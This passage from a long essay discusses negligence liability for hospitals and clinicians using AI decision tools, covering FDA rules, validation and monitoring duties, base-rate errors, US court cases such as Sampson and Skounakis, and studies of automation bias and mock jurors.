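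However, the exemption depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do, and a busy doctor may never open the explanation. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. For example, it does this for a program that predicts future heart problems from ordinary risk factors, but not for one that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours. A hospital therefore needs to find out whether the FDA reviewed its tool, and for what use.

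### Tests on patients like this one

Berz requires that users know a tool's scope, data and limits before they adopt it, a condition she calls "pre-deployment transparency". Without that information, she argues, a clinician cannot reasonably decide to use or decline the tool. She treats the explanation of individual results as a separate requirement, which applies once the tool is in use.

Studying the model can provide some of this information. Feature importance analysis measures how strongly each input affects the output. A partial dependence plot shows how the prediction changes when one input varies and the others stay the same. With these methods, VitalSign's hospital might have learned that the tool depended heavily on blood pressure, and suspected that it would work less well for patients whose normal blood pressure is unusually high or low. But it would still have needed test results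 to know how many such patients the tool missed.

Makers often advertise a single accuracy figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Berz warns that a good value does not establish that a tool is safe. The figure measures how well the model ranks patients overall, so a hospital can't learn from it how many septic patients fall below VitalSign's 25% threshold, or whether most of those patients have abnormal baselines. The hospital models in the 2025 study by Pias and colleagues, including technically advanced ones, did much worse under stress testing. Berz attributes such failures largely to a mismatch between the historical records used in training and the patients hospitals treat.

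Mello suggests that hospitals ask a developer how similar the training patients were to their own, which subgroups it analyzed and whether each had enough people, what the tool did badly, and whether they can speak to similar customers. She and Guha note that many developers are competing for hospitals' contracts. Hospitals can therefore demand information about validation, and advice on auditing the tool, as a term of the license. This makes it harder for a hospital to excuse its ignorance by saying that the developer would not share the information.

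A hospital should also run its own test where it can. The maker has an interest in good results and may have tested the tool on patients from the same sites that supplied the training data. VitalSign's hospital could have kept both screens for a few months and compared what each missed. It was already paying for the old screen, so the extra cost would have been small. A small clinic with few sepsis cases could learn little from such a trial and could more reasonably rely on an evaluation by NICE or a comparable hospital.

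The law on patient consent gives hospitals an incentive not to test how reliable a tool is for different groups of patients. Berz argues that doctors who know a tool is less reliable for a certain group may have to tell a patient in that group about the added risk. They may not have to if nobody has tested the group and nobody knows of a problem. But Berz also says that following a tool could be negligent if nobody had validated it for the patient's group, so a hospital that avoided a consent claim by not testing would expose itself to a negligence claim.

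Claims about a tool's performance in patient subgroups are harder to bring against individual physicians than against the hospital. Mello and Guha found that uneven performance makes it hard to prove that a physician should have known an output was unreliable for a particular patient.

### Updates and monitoring

A tool that was fit when the hospital bought it can become unfit later. In the Georgia Court of Appeals' *Ambrose v. Saint Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta, Inc* (2014), a patient alleged that a microscope had burned him during spinal surgery. According to Midpage's summary of the case, he said that the hospital had provided unsafe equipment, had not adequately updated the software and had not warned the surgeon. The trial court dismissed the suit because he had not filed an expert's affidavit, which Georgia requires in malpractice cases.

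He argued on appeal that his claim was for ordinary negligence by an institution and did not concern professional judgment. Mello and Guha report that the plaintiffs could sue on that basis because the software managed administrative functions. A court that treats an uninstalled update as ordinary negligence need not defer to medical custom. A hospital's choice of alarm threshold for VitalSign involves more medical judgment, so a court would probably want experts to address it.

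Installing every update immediately can be unsafe, because a new version may fix one fault but change how the tool behaves for some patients. The hospital's earlier tests may then no longer apply. Someone has to check the tool's results after each significant change to it, and whenever the hospital's patients or record-keeping change.

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty, both for the companies that make AI systems and for deployers, the organizations that use them. Medical devices that need outside review count as high-risk. Berz explains that deployers of high-risk systems must monitor how the systems operate and keep their automatically generated logs for at least six months. Makers must state in the instructions how accurate the system should be, how they tested it and what could affect its performance, so a hospital has something to compare its own results with.

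These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already need safety certification, which would include most diagnostic devices. Until the duties apply, a European patient can still argue that a careful hospital would have monitored its tools. After that, a breach could directly support a negligence claim in some countries. Berz gives the example of Germany, where a person can recover damages for harm caused by breaking a law meant to protect people like her.

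### Which tools need the most scrutiny

Hospitals cannot study all their software as closely as they would a sepsis alarm. Mello and Guha propose that hospitals decide how closely to scrutinize a tool based on four factors: how likely it is to make errors and of what kind, how likely someone is to catch an error before it harms a patient, how serious the harm would be, and how likely an injured patient is to obtain compensation. Mello's slides also count a clinician's failure to follow correct output as an error.

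The first three factors fit Hand's formula closely. The probability of harm is the chance of an error multiplied by the chance that nobody catches it. Suppose a program that drafts discharge letters makes a serious mistake in 1 letter in 50, and doctors catch 95% of these mistakes. One letter in 1,000 reaches a patient with a serious mistake. Now suppose an alarm fails for 1 patient in 200, but nurses catch 20% of its failures because nothing prompts them to look. One patient in 250 suffers an uncaught failure. The alarm makes errors a quarter as often as the letter program, but its uncaught errors are four times as common and probably more dangerous.

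Mello's version of Hand's formula adds a factor for compensation, which is how attractive a patient's case would be to a plaintiff's lawyer. This factor helps a hospital predict its legal costs, but it has nothing to do with reasonable care. If a hospital monitored a tool less closely because the patients it harmed were unlikely to sue, a written record of that reasoning would hurt its defense in court.

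### When most positive results are wrong

Even a well-validated tool can be wrong most of the time when it reports a disease. Berz gives the example of a routine mammogram for women with no symptoms or family history of breast cancer. About 1% of them have the disease. The test detects 90% of the cancers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 9% of the healthy women (its false positive rate).

Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore

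9 ÷ (9 + 89) ≈ 9%

A radiologist who mistakes the test's sensitivity for the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease might tell her that this chance is 90%. Berz notes that even well-trained professionals make this mistake, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

The result is still useful, because it raises the chance of cancer from 1% to 9%. A doctor would be unreasonable to ignore it and could reasonably order another scan. Operating on this result alone would be very hard to defend, since about ten in eleven of the women would have surgery they did not need, and a further test is a small burden by comparison. One more test might not be enough. If a second test were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, it would flag about 8 of the 9 women with cancer and 8 of the 89 without it, so a woman with two positive results would have only an even chance of having the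 disease.

In an emergency such as sepsis, the same 9% could justify acting at once. If the first treatment is fairly safe and delay could be fatal, a doctor can reasonably start it while waiting for tests. The reasonable response depends on the harm from treating a healthy patient, the harm from waiting and the time a check would take.

These figures also show how a maker's honest claims can mislead a hospital. Suppose the maker tested the tool at a specialist clinic where 10% of patients had the disease. Of 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 81, so 53% of its positive results would be right. At a general hospital where 1% of patients have the disease, only 9% would be right, even though the sensitivity and false positive rate are the same. The hospital should work out what share of positive results are right for its own patients and tell its staff. A doctor who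 has that figure and still treats each positive result as near-certain has no good excuse under a competence standard, even if her colleagues do the same.

Negative results are much more reliable than positive ones for women with no symptoms, since only 1 of the 902 whom the test clears has cancer. They are less reliable for patients who already look ill. Suppose that 30% of patients who look as ill as Mr. Park have sepsis, and that VitalSign detects only half of the cases among patients with abnormal baselines. Of 1,000 such patients, it would miss 150 with sepsis and, with the same 9% false positive rate, leave 637 without it unflagged. Nearly one in five of the unflagged patients would have sepsis. Dee could not have calculated this without figures from the hospital, but she could see how ill Mr. Park looked.

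## Following or overriding advice in medicine

VitalSign had sent no alert about Mr. Park, but Dee could see that he looked ill. Even if the hospital was right to buy the tool, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable nurse would have given the missing alert more weight than his appearance.

Courts have seldom had to decide whether a clinician was negligent in following or overriding software's advice. The 51 decisions that Mello and Guha studied include some from outside health care, and few concern AI. Some of the medical cases are about software that manages care, such as the ordering system in *Lowe*. Others are about software inside devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, for example, a patient received a lethal dose of morphine after someone made a mistake reprogramming an infusion pump. Only the remaining medical cases involve clinicians who consulted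 software before deciding on care. In those, patients sue the developer for bad design, the physician for relying on bad advice, or both. Mello and Guha mention no physician in these cases who was sued for rejecting good advice.

Mello and Guha found that courts don't seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software. Decisions about older programs may therefore become precedents for AI, even though an expert can usually read the rules in an older program and often can't do the same for an AI model.

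### A normal result in Alabama

The Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) concerned a program that compared test results with set protocols. In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, aged 29, visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. His father had died eight months earlier, at 56, of a congenital heart defect affecting the right ventricle, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it.

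Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic and licensed a screening program from a Texas company, HeartWise. The clinic's staff gave Sampson up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to Texas, where HeartWise employees entered them into the company's software, which labeled each result "normal" or "abnormal". No independent doctor reviewed the data before the results went back to the clinic.

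One of the tests was a limited ultrasound of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The clinic's technician took the measurements, and the software labeled them normal. Saylor did not believe that HeartWise ever received the images, and he testified that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. In September a nurse practitioner reviewed the results with Sampson and his mother. According to the mother, the nurse told him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco, but said he was otherwise healthy. He collapsed and died on October 5. A private autopsy attributed his death to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a different congenital heart condition from his father's.

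His widow sued the doctors, the clinic and HeartWise for negligence, and the clinic and HeartWise also for fraud. The trial judge ruled for every defendant without a trial. On appeal, the Supreme Court revived the negligence claim against the doctors and the clinic, but only because they had contested just the fraud claim and never asked the judge to dismiss the negligence claim. Two of the nine justices would have let the judgment stand because the widow had not first raised the mistake with the trial judge.

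Mello and Guha write that *Sampson* could go to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinized the software's output or reached the right decision on their own. The opinion doesn't support reading the case as a ruling on that allegation, because the court never considered whether the doctors' reliance was reasonable. *Sampson* is therefore weak authority for any rule about following software.

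Mello and Guha say the software wrongly classified Sampson as normal, but neither of the widow's medical experts faulted the label it gave his measurements. Joseph Salloum, a cardiologist, blamed the clinic for putting Sampson through the program, which he said was built for people in their fifties and looked for conditions that almost never occur at 29. Jared Ellis, a family doctor, pointed out that a limited ultrasound of the left ventricle does not examine the rest of the heart. The father's defect was in the right ventricle.

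The label may therefore have been correct but still a poor reason to reassure Sampson. He wanted to know whether he had inherited a heart defect, and the software could show only that certain measurements fell within a given range. A jury might well decide that a competent doctor would have noticed the difference and sent him to a cardiologist. In their defense, the doctors could point out that Saylor had read the electrocardiogram (EKG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and found it normal, and that Ellis agreed with him. Salloum, however, thought the recording was too poor to interpret.

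### Why the developer escaped the negligence claim

The widow's negligence claim against HeartWise failed for several reasons. The license left final decisions about patient care to the clinic. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and using accurate protocols, and she had not accused it of failing at either. She complained instead that it had not diagnosed Sampson, read his scans or referred him to a specialist, all of which were the doctors' work. She had also conceded that Alabama's medical liability statute, which governs claims about medical care, did not apply to HeartWise.

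A better-prepared case might succeed. The court agreed that a material mistake in the software's results could foreseeably injure a patient. A plaintiff whose expert testified that the protocols used the wrong range for young adults would at least have challenged something HeartWise controlled. Mello and Guha report that courts in other cases have allowed negligence claims against software developers to proceed.

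The fraud claim against HeartWise survived because the court held that a jury could find that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to go. His mother testified that the family had looked at the site together before booking. The court did not consider whether HeartWise's advertising was true, because the company had not raised that argument before the trial judge. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because Sampson saw the waiting-room sign and brochure only after he had arrived for his appointment.

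HeartWise defended against the negligence claim by arguing that it sold a screening tool and left diagnosis to doctors. But it told patients in its brochure that the assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. When a company claims more for its product in its advertising than in the license, it makes it harder for users to know what a normal result means. A doctor has less excuse than a patient for believing the advertising, because she can read the license and should know what a limited ultrasound can detect.

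### A dangerous prescription in New Jersey

*Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018) concerned a combination of phendimetrazine and liothyronine that software had allegedly endorsed. Weiss (2018), in *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, explains that Dr. Sotillo prescribed the combination to help Melissa Skounakis lose weight. She died of a blocked coronary artery, and her husband sued both Sotillo and Dr. G's Franchising Companies, which had supplied the software.

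The husband's expert, a cardiologist named Decter, said that the two drugs were well known to be harmful together and that a program recommending them fell below the standard of care. The trial judge refused to let him testify because he was not a software expert, and then ruled for both defendants. An appeals court reversed in March 2018, holding that Decter was criticizing the choice of drugs and that a practicing doctor could do that without knowing how the program worked.

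Like *Sampson*, the appeal did not decide whether the doctor's reliance was reasonable. But it does help some plaintiffs who struggle to identify a specific defect in software, because when the output is a treatment, a doctor can judge it like any other treatment. This would not have helped Sampson's widow much, because the label on a set of measurements can be accurate even when the patient needs more tests.

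Weiss expects courts to hold that Sotillo had a duty to use her own medical judgment and could not delegate it to a program. He also notes that the label for liothyronine cautions against using it for weight loss and prominently warns against combining it with drugs like phendimetrazine. If he is right, the claim against Sotillo looks strong even if the program was usually reliable. The label was independent of the program, and she could have read it in a few minutes, much as a lawyer can look up a citation.

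The label might also help the software company. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a drug maker meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. Weiss asks whether a software company could use the same defense if its program told doctors to consult the label. The appeals court did not address this. The argument seems weaker for the software company, because the drug maker warned against the combination while the program allegedly endorsed it. A general instruction to read the label does little to correct a specific recommendation that contradicts the label.

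### Alerts that doctors dismiss

A doctor who dismisses a correct warning has the opposite problem from Sotillo. Hospital ordering systems issue automatic warnings about possible drug interactions and other dangers, and often issue too many. In *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, Greenberg and Ridgely (2011) cautioned that doctors may develop "alert fatigue" and that too many warnings could increase the risk of malpractice. In another article, they quote complaints from organizations using these systems that many alerts are "clinically unhelpful".

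The legal risk of overriding an alert comes partly from hindsight. After an injury, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the one alert that mattered and the time the doctor closed it. The jury may not see the hundreds of useless alerts the doctor closed in the same week. To judge her fairly, a court should ask how often such alerts were right and how much time she had to consider each.

Even if most alerts are unimportant, a doctor isn't excused for closing them unread. Suppose she receives 60 a day, and 1 in 300 would prevent a serious injury if she read it. Reading an alert takes 20 seconds, so reading them all would take 20 minutes a day and prevent a serious injury about every five days. Under Hand's formula, preventing a serious injury is easily worth 100 minutes of reading. Investigating each alert for ten minutes would take ten hours a day, and no court could expect that. A reasonable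 doctor would read every alert and investigate those that warn of grave harm or fit the patient.

The hospital can do more than the doctor to increase the proportion of alerts that matter. If it could remove 50 of the 60 daily alerts without losing any that mattered, 1 in 50 of the remaining alerts would prevent a serious injury. The doctor could then investigate all ten in 100 minutes. A hospital that knew its staff were closing alerts unread and did nothing would have trouble putting all the blame on a doctor who closed an important one.

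### Eight combinations of advice and response

In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen sorted cases of automated medical advice by whether the advice matched standard care, whether it was right, and whether the doctor followed it. Of the eight possible combinations, the doctor is likely to be liable only in those that involve both an injury and a departure from standard care.

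Suppose standard care for a patient like Mr. Park is to start antibiotics as soon as a doctor suspects sepsis. A program's advice is then standard if it recommends starting them and non-standard if it recommends waiting for a test.

| Advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and right | No injury | Injury, doctor liable |
| Standard but wrong | Injury, doctor not liable | No injury |
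| Non-standard but right | No injury | Injury, doctor not liable |
| Non-standard and wrong | Injury, doctor liable | No injury |

A doctor who always gives standard care is never liable in this table, whatever the program recommends. The law therefore gives her little reason to follow unusual advice, even from a program that is usually right. She may have to pay damages if she follows such advice and it is wrong, but the patient bears the loss if she rejects it and it is right. A cautious doctor would thus use the program to confirm what she already planned to do. This can still catch lapses, but a hospital that bought the program for new insights would get little from it.

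The table is most reliable where the profession agrees on one treatment. Under *Bolam*, two treatments can both be proper, and a doctor who chooses either is usually safe from liability. Standard care also changes. If a respected body tells doctors to use the program to decide when to give antibiotics, a doctor who delays them on its recommendation may be giving standard care, even if the same delay would have been careless a year earlier.

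In the two American cases, the table gives a clearer answer for Sotillo than for Sampson's doctors. If Decter was right about the drugs, Sotillo followed advice that was both non-standard and wrong. In *Sampson* the software gave no advice about whether to refer the patient, so a jury would have to decide whether a competent doctor would have referred a 29-year-old with his family history despite a normal screening result. If so, that result is no defense.

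### When a doctor has to follow the tool

Berz asks when a doctor would have to follow a tool's recommendation. She starts from her conditions for a duty to use the tool at all, which include approval and endorsement by a body such as NICE. She expects professional custom to replace endorsement as a tool becomes established.

The doctor must also use the tool within its intended scope and for a suitable patient. Salloum's evidence suggests that Sampson was not suitable for the HeartWise program.

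Finally, the doctor must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced its recommendation, though Berz doesn't require her to understand the whole model. The software might show a score such as "malignancy risk: 0.72" along with the features of the lesion that raised it, a range of uncertainty, and a note on whether the patient differs from those in the training data. The doctor can then compare this information with what she knows about the patient.

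The duty Berz describes is fairly mild. If an endorsed tool gives a high-confidence recommendation within its scope and in line with prevailing standards, she expects a reasonable doctor "at least to engage with" it and to question it where appropriate. The doctor can still reject the advice for a good reason.

A hypothetical example suggests why requiring a doctor to have reasons is better than requiring her always to follow a tool or always to override it. Suppose she and the tool disagree about 100 patients, and the tool is right about 70 of them and she is right about the other 30. If she always follows the tool, 70 patients get the right diagnosis. If she always overrides it, 30 do. Suppose also that in 20 of the cases she has a specific reason to doubt the tool, such as a test result it did not have, and that she is right in 15 of those. If she overrides the tool only in those 20 cases,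 15 of those patients and 65 of the other 80 get the right diagnosis, for a total of 80.

The law can ease the tension that Clyde & Co noted between human oversight and tools that may outperform the human by giving a doctor freedom to override without treating every override as equally good. But the benefit depends on how good her reasons are. If she had been right in only 5 of the 20 cases, 70 would have fallen to 60.

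The tool's purpose also matters. Berz thinks reliance is riskier when a tool mainly saves time. A program that shows radiologists urgent scans first may shorten the wait for patients with dangerous conditions. But a low ranking is a poor reason to read a scan less carefully, because the program is only meant to put the scans in a better order.

### When following the tool is careless

Berz imagines a doctor who uses an AI tool to detect early tumors of the nervous system. The tool misses a brain tumor, the doctor orders no further tests, and the tumor causes irreversible harm before anyone finds it. If NICE had recommended the tool, Berz would start from the view that the doctor acted reasonably, but several facts could change the result.

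The instructions may specify when to check an output. Berz mentions rapid tests with high specificity, meaning they seldom flag healthy people. Such a test can still miss many sick people, so a positive result may be trustworthy while a negative one needs confirmation. A doctor who knew only that the test was "accurate" could easily rely on a negative result without confirming it.

The doctor may also have had reason to doubt the tool itself. Berz mentions tools that nobody had validated for the patient's group and tools known to give inconsistent answers. Some AI systems involve chance and may produce different results from the same scan. If a doctor has seen this happen, a single reassuring result is weak evidence.

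Other clinical evidence, such as the patient's history, symptoms or laboratory results, may contradict the output. Such evidence can be a warning sign, meaning a fact that should prompt a reasonable person to check. The family's case against Dee is strongest here, because she didn't have to know anything about machine learning to see that Mr. Park was getting worse. Her best answer would be that his vital signs had been abnormal ever since the operation, so they gave her little warning. The family would then ask how they had changed.

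Berz thinks that when a mistake could be fatal, the lack of any discernible reason for an output may be enough to require further inquiry. Taken literally, this would be a heavy burden on staff using a sepsis alarm, which may never give a reason for not sounding. A hospital could meet the requirement more sensibly with a routine, such as having nurses examine unflagged high-risk patients every few hours. The nurses would then have independent evidence without having to interpret the tool.

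Independent evidence can also justify relying on a tool that nobody understands. Berz accepts that a doctor can reasonably follow an unexplained output when physical examination, imaging or laboratory tests confirm it. The doctor is then relying largely on the other evidence, however.

### Misleading explanations

One objection to Berz's condition about explanations is that an explanation of an AI output can itself mislead. She accepts that explanations and confidence scores can overwhelm doctors, and that both misplaced trust and undue skepticism can distort their decisions. She cites a 2021 article by Boris Babic and colleagues, *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, on the opacity of these systems.

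Part of the problem is how the explanation methods work. One that Berz recommends, LIME, builds a simpler model that imitates the original around a single prediction. The doctor sees the simpler model's reasons, which may not be how the original reached its answer. Another, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs. A large share for blood pressure shows that it affected the score, but not that the model was right to give it so much weight. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result. A map can highlight the correct part of a lung even when the model has misread what is there.

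An explanation is still useful if doctors use it mainly to find errors. Suppose a tool is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and its explanation looks plausible in 95% of the cases it gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. Of the 935 answers with plausible explanations, 80 are wrong, or about 9%, which is barely better than the overall rate of 10%. Of the 65 answers with implausible explanations, 20 are wrong, or about 31%.

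Given these figures, a doctor has good reason to check a result when its explanation is strange, and little reason to skip the check when the explanation is sensible. If a saliency map for a suspected lung tumor highlights a label in the corner of the X-ray, the doctor should distrust the result. If it highlights a shadow in the lung, she knows where to look but still has to examine the shadow herself. Berz takes a similar view of the first situation, saying that a doctor may be liable if she ignores a map that contradicts the prediction and does not test the output by traditional methods.

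The objection weakens her claim that a duty to follow requires an explanation. Doctors act on laboratory results without an explanation of how the machine produced them, because someone has shown that the machine works for patients like theirs. Good validation could justify reliance on an AI tool in the same way. A doctor would still need to know when the tool is likely to fail, so Berz's suggestion that the software flag patients who differ from the training data may be more useful than a list of reasons for the score.

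### Resolving a disagreement

A court will often learn more from how a doctor handled a disagreement with a tool than from whether she followed it. Victor Moldovan, a lawyer quoted in Kusterbeck's article on emergency medicine, says that a doctor who departs from a recommended course has not necessarily violated her duty, and that following it does not protect her from a lawsuit. In either case, she has to decide whether the recommendation suits the patient.

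The information the tool used is usually the easiest thing to check. Pursuit's *Who is at fault when medical software gets it wrong?* describes a patient who is leaving the hospital after a heart attack. An alert recommends a drug because it assumes he is not already taking it. The doctor can check that assumption against his medication list or ask him. If the information is wrong, correcting it may resolve a disagreement between the doctor and the tool without anyone having to decide which has better judgment. The article concludes that the doctor would probably be liable under Australian law if the software malfunctioned and the patient came to harm.

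If the inputs are right, the doctor needs evidence that does not come from the tool. Running the same software again is a weak check, because it can show that the tool is unstable but may also just repeat a mistake. A blood test, a new scan or a careful examination is better because it is likely to fail for different reasons. For Sampson, an obvious check would have been a complete ultrasound of the heart, interpreted by a cardiologist.

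A second opinion can help when the evidence remains unclear. Berz considers several ways to settle a disagreement between a doctor and an algorithm. Letting the algorithm decide is fast and consistent but may overlook the patient's circumstances. Asking another doctor adds human expertise but takes time and can be subjective. Telling the patient about the disagreement respects his right to choose, but he usually cannot judge which side is more reliable. Berz suggests combining algorithmic analysis with a second medical opinion, and automatically sending high-risk or low-confidence cases to human review. Ideally, the second doctor should form a view before seeing the software's answer, because automation bias may otherwise lead the doctor to repeat it.

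Hospitals can decide in advance who will give that opinion. Berz notes that the English health system already has ways to handle disputes among professionals about a patient's best interests, including peer review and ethics consultation, and sees no reason not to extend them to disagreements with an algorithm's output. She also suggests standing panels of experts in medicine, data science, law and ethics. A panel could review repeated disagreements and check whether the doctors or the tool had been right more often. A panel would be too slow for a patient with sepsis, who needs a senior doctor at the bedside within minutes.

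The doctor should also record what she decided and why. In *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid*, an article for emergency physicians, Sittig recommends documenting that the clinician saw the recommendation, thought about it and made a decision. If she was wrong, he says, the mistake will then look more like an error of judgment than "simple carelessness". A useful note would give a reason specific to the patient, such as "alert assumes normal kidney function; today's test shows otherwise". A standard phrase chosen from a menu to close the alert, such as "clinical judgment", doesn't show that she considered the recommendation.

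## What users notice and how jurors judge them

Rules about when to question a tool depend on people being able to tell when it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether doctors can by giving them bad advice, without telling them it was bad, and measuring how it affected their decisions. Other researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors and judge a doctor who followed or rejected a tool's advice.

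### Doctors who receive wrong advice

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times. They first worked alone, then with an AI's recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category on the scale for grading suspicious findings, so the wrong advice was plausible.

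When the advice came before the radiologists formed a view, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases, or 36%. When it came afterwards, they gave up a correct first reading in 61 of 180 cases, or 34%. Reading the image first seems to have given them little protection, although the two figures measure slightly different mistakes. Half the mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital's system would be, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary screening.

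Chatbots can mislead doctors too, even after training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Clyde & Co advises hospitals to train their staff, but a hospital can't assume that training alone will make them catch errors.

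Doctors were harder to mislead in an experiment reported in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. When a language model gave a wrong answer with a fluent explanation, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. The difficulty of the cases may explain some of the difference between studies, since a doctor who is already sure of a diagnosis needs advice less.

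Doctors also fail to benefit from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%. A law that punished only excessive trust in AI would not address this failure.

### Experience, explanations and warnings

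Experience helped Pesapane's radiologists only somewhat. When wrong advice came first and had no heatmap, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases, compared with 30% for the most experienced. These figures are rough because each level had only two radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 radiology residents, found a much larger benefit from training, but the residents worked from written descriptions rather than images.

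The heatmaps halved how often Pesapane's radiologists followed wrong advice, from 36% to 18%. Even with them, the most experienced radiologists made errors in about one in six altered cases. All six radiologists saw the heatmaps in their last session, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, however, explanations did not produce a statistically significant improvement in clinicians' accuracy when the AI's predictions were systematically biased. Accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A hospital that buys a tool for its explanations should therefore test whether they help its own staff find mistakes.

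Warnings about particular answers look more promising. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial of 72 physicians with AI training. They worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the researchers had put clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light color and a score derived from three other language models. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

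However, the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones. If all the models share a gap in their training, they may all approve the same wrong answer. The doctor would then see a green light beside that answer, which could make her less careful than if she had no warning system.

### Would a reasonable professional have caught the error?

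A patient's expert witness may testify that any competent radiologist would have noticed the AI's mistake. Pesapane's results make that claim harder to accept without evidence. The radiologists in his study resisted the wrong advice in most cases, but even the experienced ones followed it often enough that a single failure is weak evidence about a radiologist's competence.

A common mistake is not automatically reasonable. Few radiologists would defend overlooking a visible tumor as a practice, so *Bolam* and the American competence standard give little protection here. The experiments help the defense most by countering hindsight, because an expert who already knows where the tumor is will find it easily and may sincerely believe that everyone else would have.

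A better test would be to give the scan to several radiologists who know nothing about the lawsuit, mixed in with ordinary scans, with the same AI output and about as much time as the defendant had. If two out of ten found the tumor, a court could hardly say that every competent radiologist would have found it. If nine found it, the defendant would need to explain why she missed it.

The kind of error also matters. Pesapane's team deliberately made the wrong advice plausible, so their results do little to excuse a user who missed a mistake that a drug label or a legal database would have exposed within minutes.

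A court could expect Dee to notice that Mr. Park was getting worse, but not to discover that VitalSign performed poorly across many patients. Sánchez describes a sepsis model whose weakness had not been revealed by routine use in hospitals. When researchers tested it independently, its area under the curve was only 0.63, not much better than chance. A nurse sees too few cases, and learns the outcome of too few of them, to estimate a tool's error rate.

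### How mock jurors judge a doctor's choice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether the public judges doctors as legal scholars had predicted. In March 2020 they gave a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Each participant read one of four versions. An approved AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and her physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version.

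Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher score meant the physician was less likely to be liable. The table gives the average scores.

| AI's recommendation | Physician accepts it | Physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Giving standard care and following the tool each improved the physician's rating, but following the tool made more difference. On average, physicians who accepted its advice scored about 1.2 points higher than those who rejected it, while giving the standard dose rather than the other dose added about 0.7 points.

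Participants in the study by Tobia and colleagues rated a physician who rejected nonstandard AI advice and gave standard care slightly lower than one who accepted such advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen had expected standard care to protect a doctor legally whatever the AI recommended. Tobia and colleagues found a similar pattern in participants' ratings when they asked whether most physicians would have made the same decision. A rule based on professional custom may therefore protect doctors less than it appears to if jurors assume that following the tool is customary.

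A later replication found the same pattern among Americans, but with smaller differences. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) used the same cancer story with participants recruited in 2023 and 2024. The 1,202 Americans in the analysis gave average scores of 5.45 for accepting standard advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. For nonstandard advice, the scores were 5.16 and 5.03, a difference that was not statistically significant. Averaged as before, the benefit of following the tool was about 0.4 points, a third of the 2020 figure.

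Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides a malpractice case, so physicians' views matter more there than the public's. The physicians were more lenient overall than either group of laypeople. They rated doctors who accepted standard and nonstandard advice about equally, and gave their lowest scores to a doctor who rejected standard advice. German experts may therefore judge a doctor who follows unusual advice less harshly than the scholars predicted.

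### Radiologists who disagree with the software

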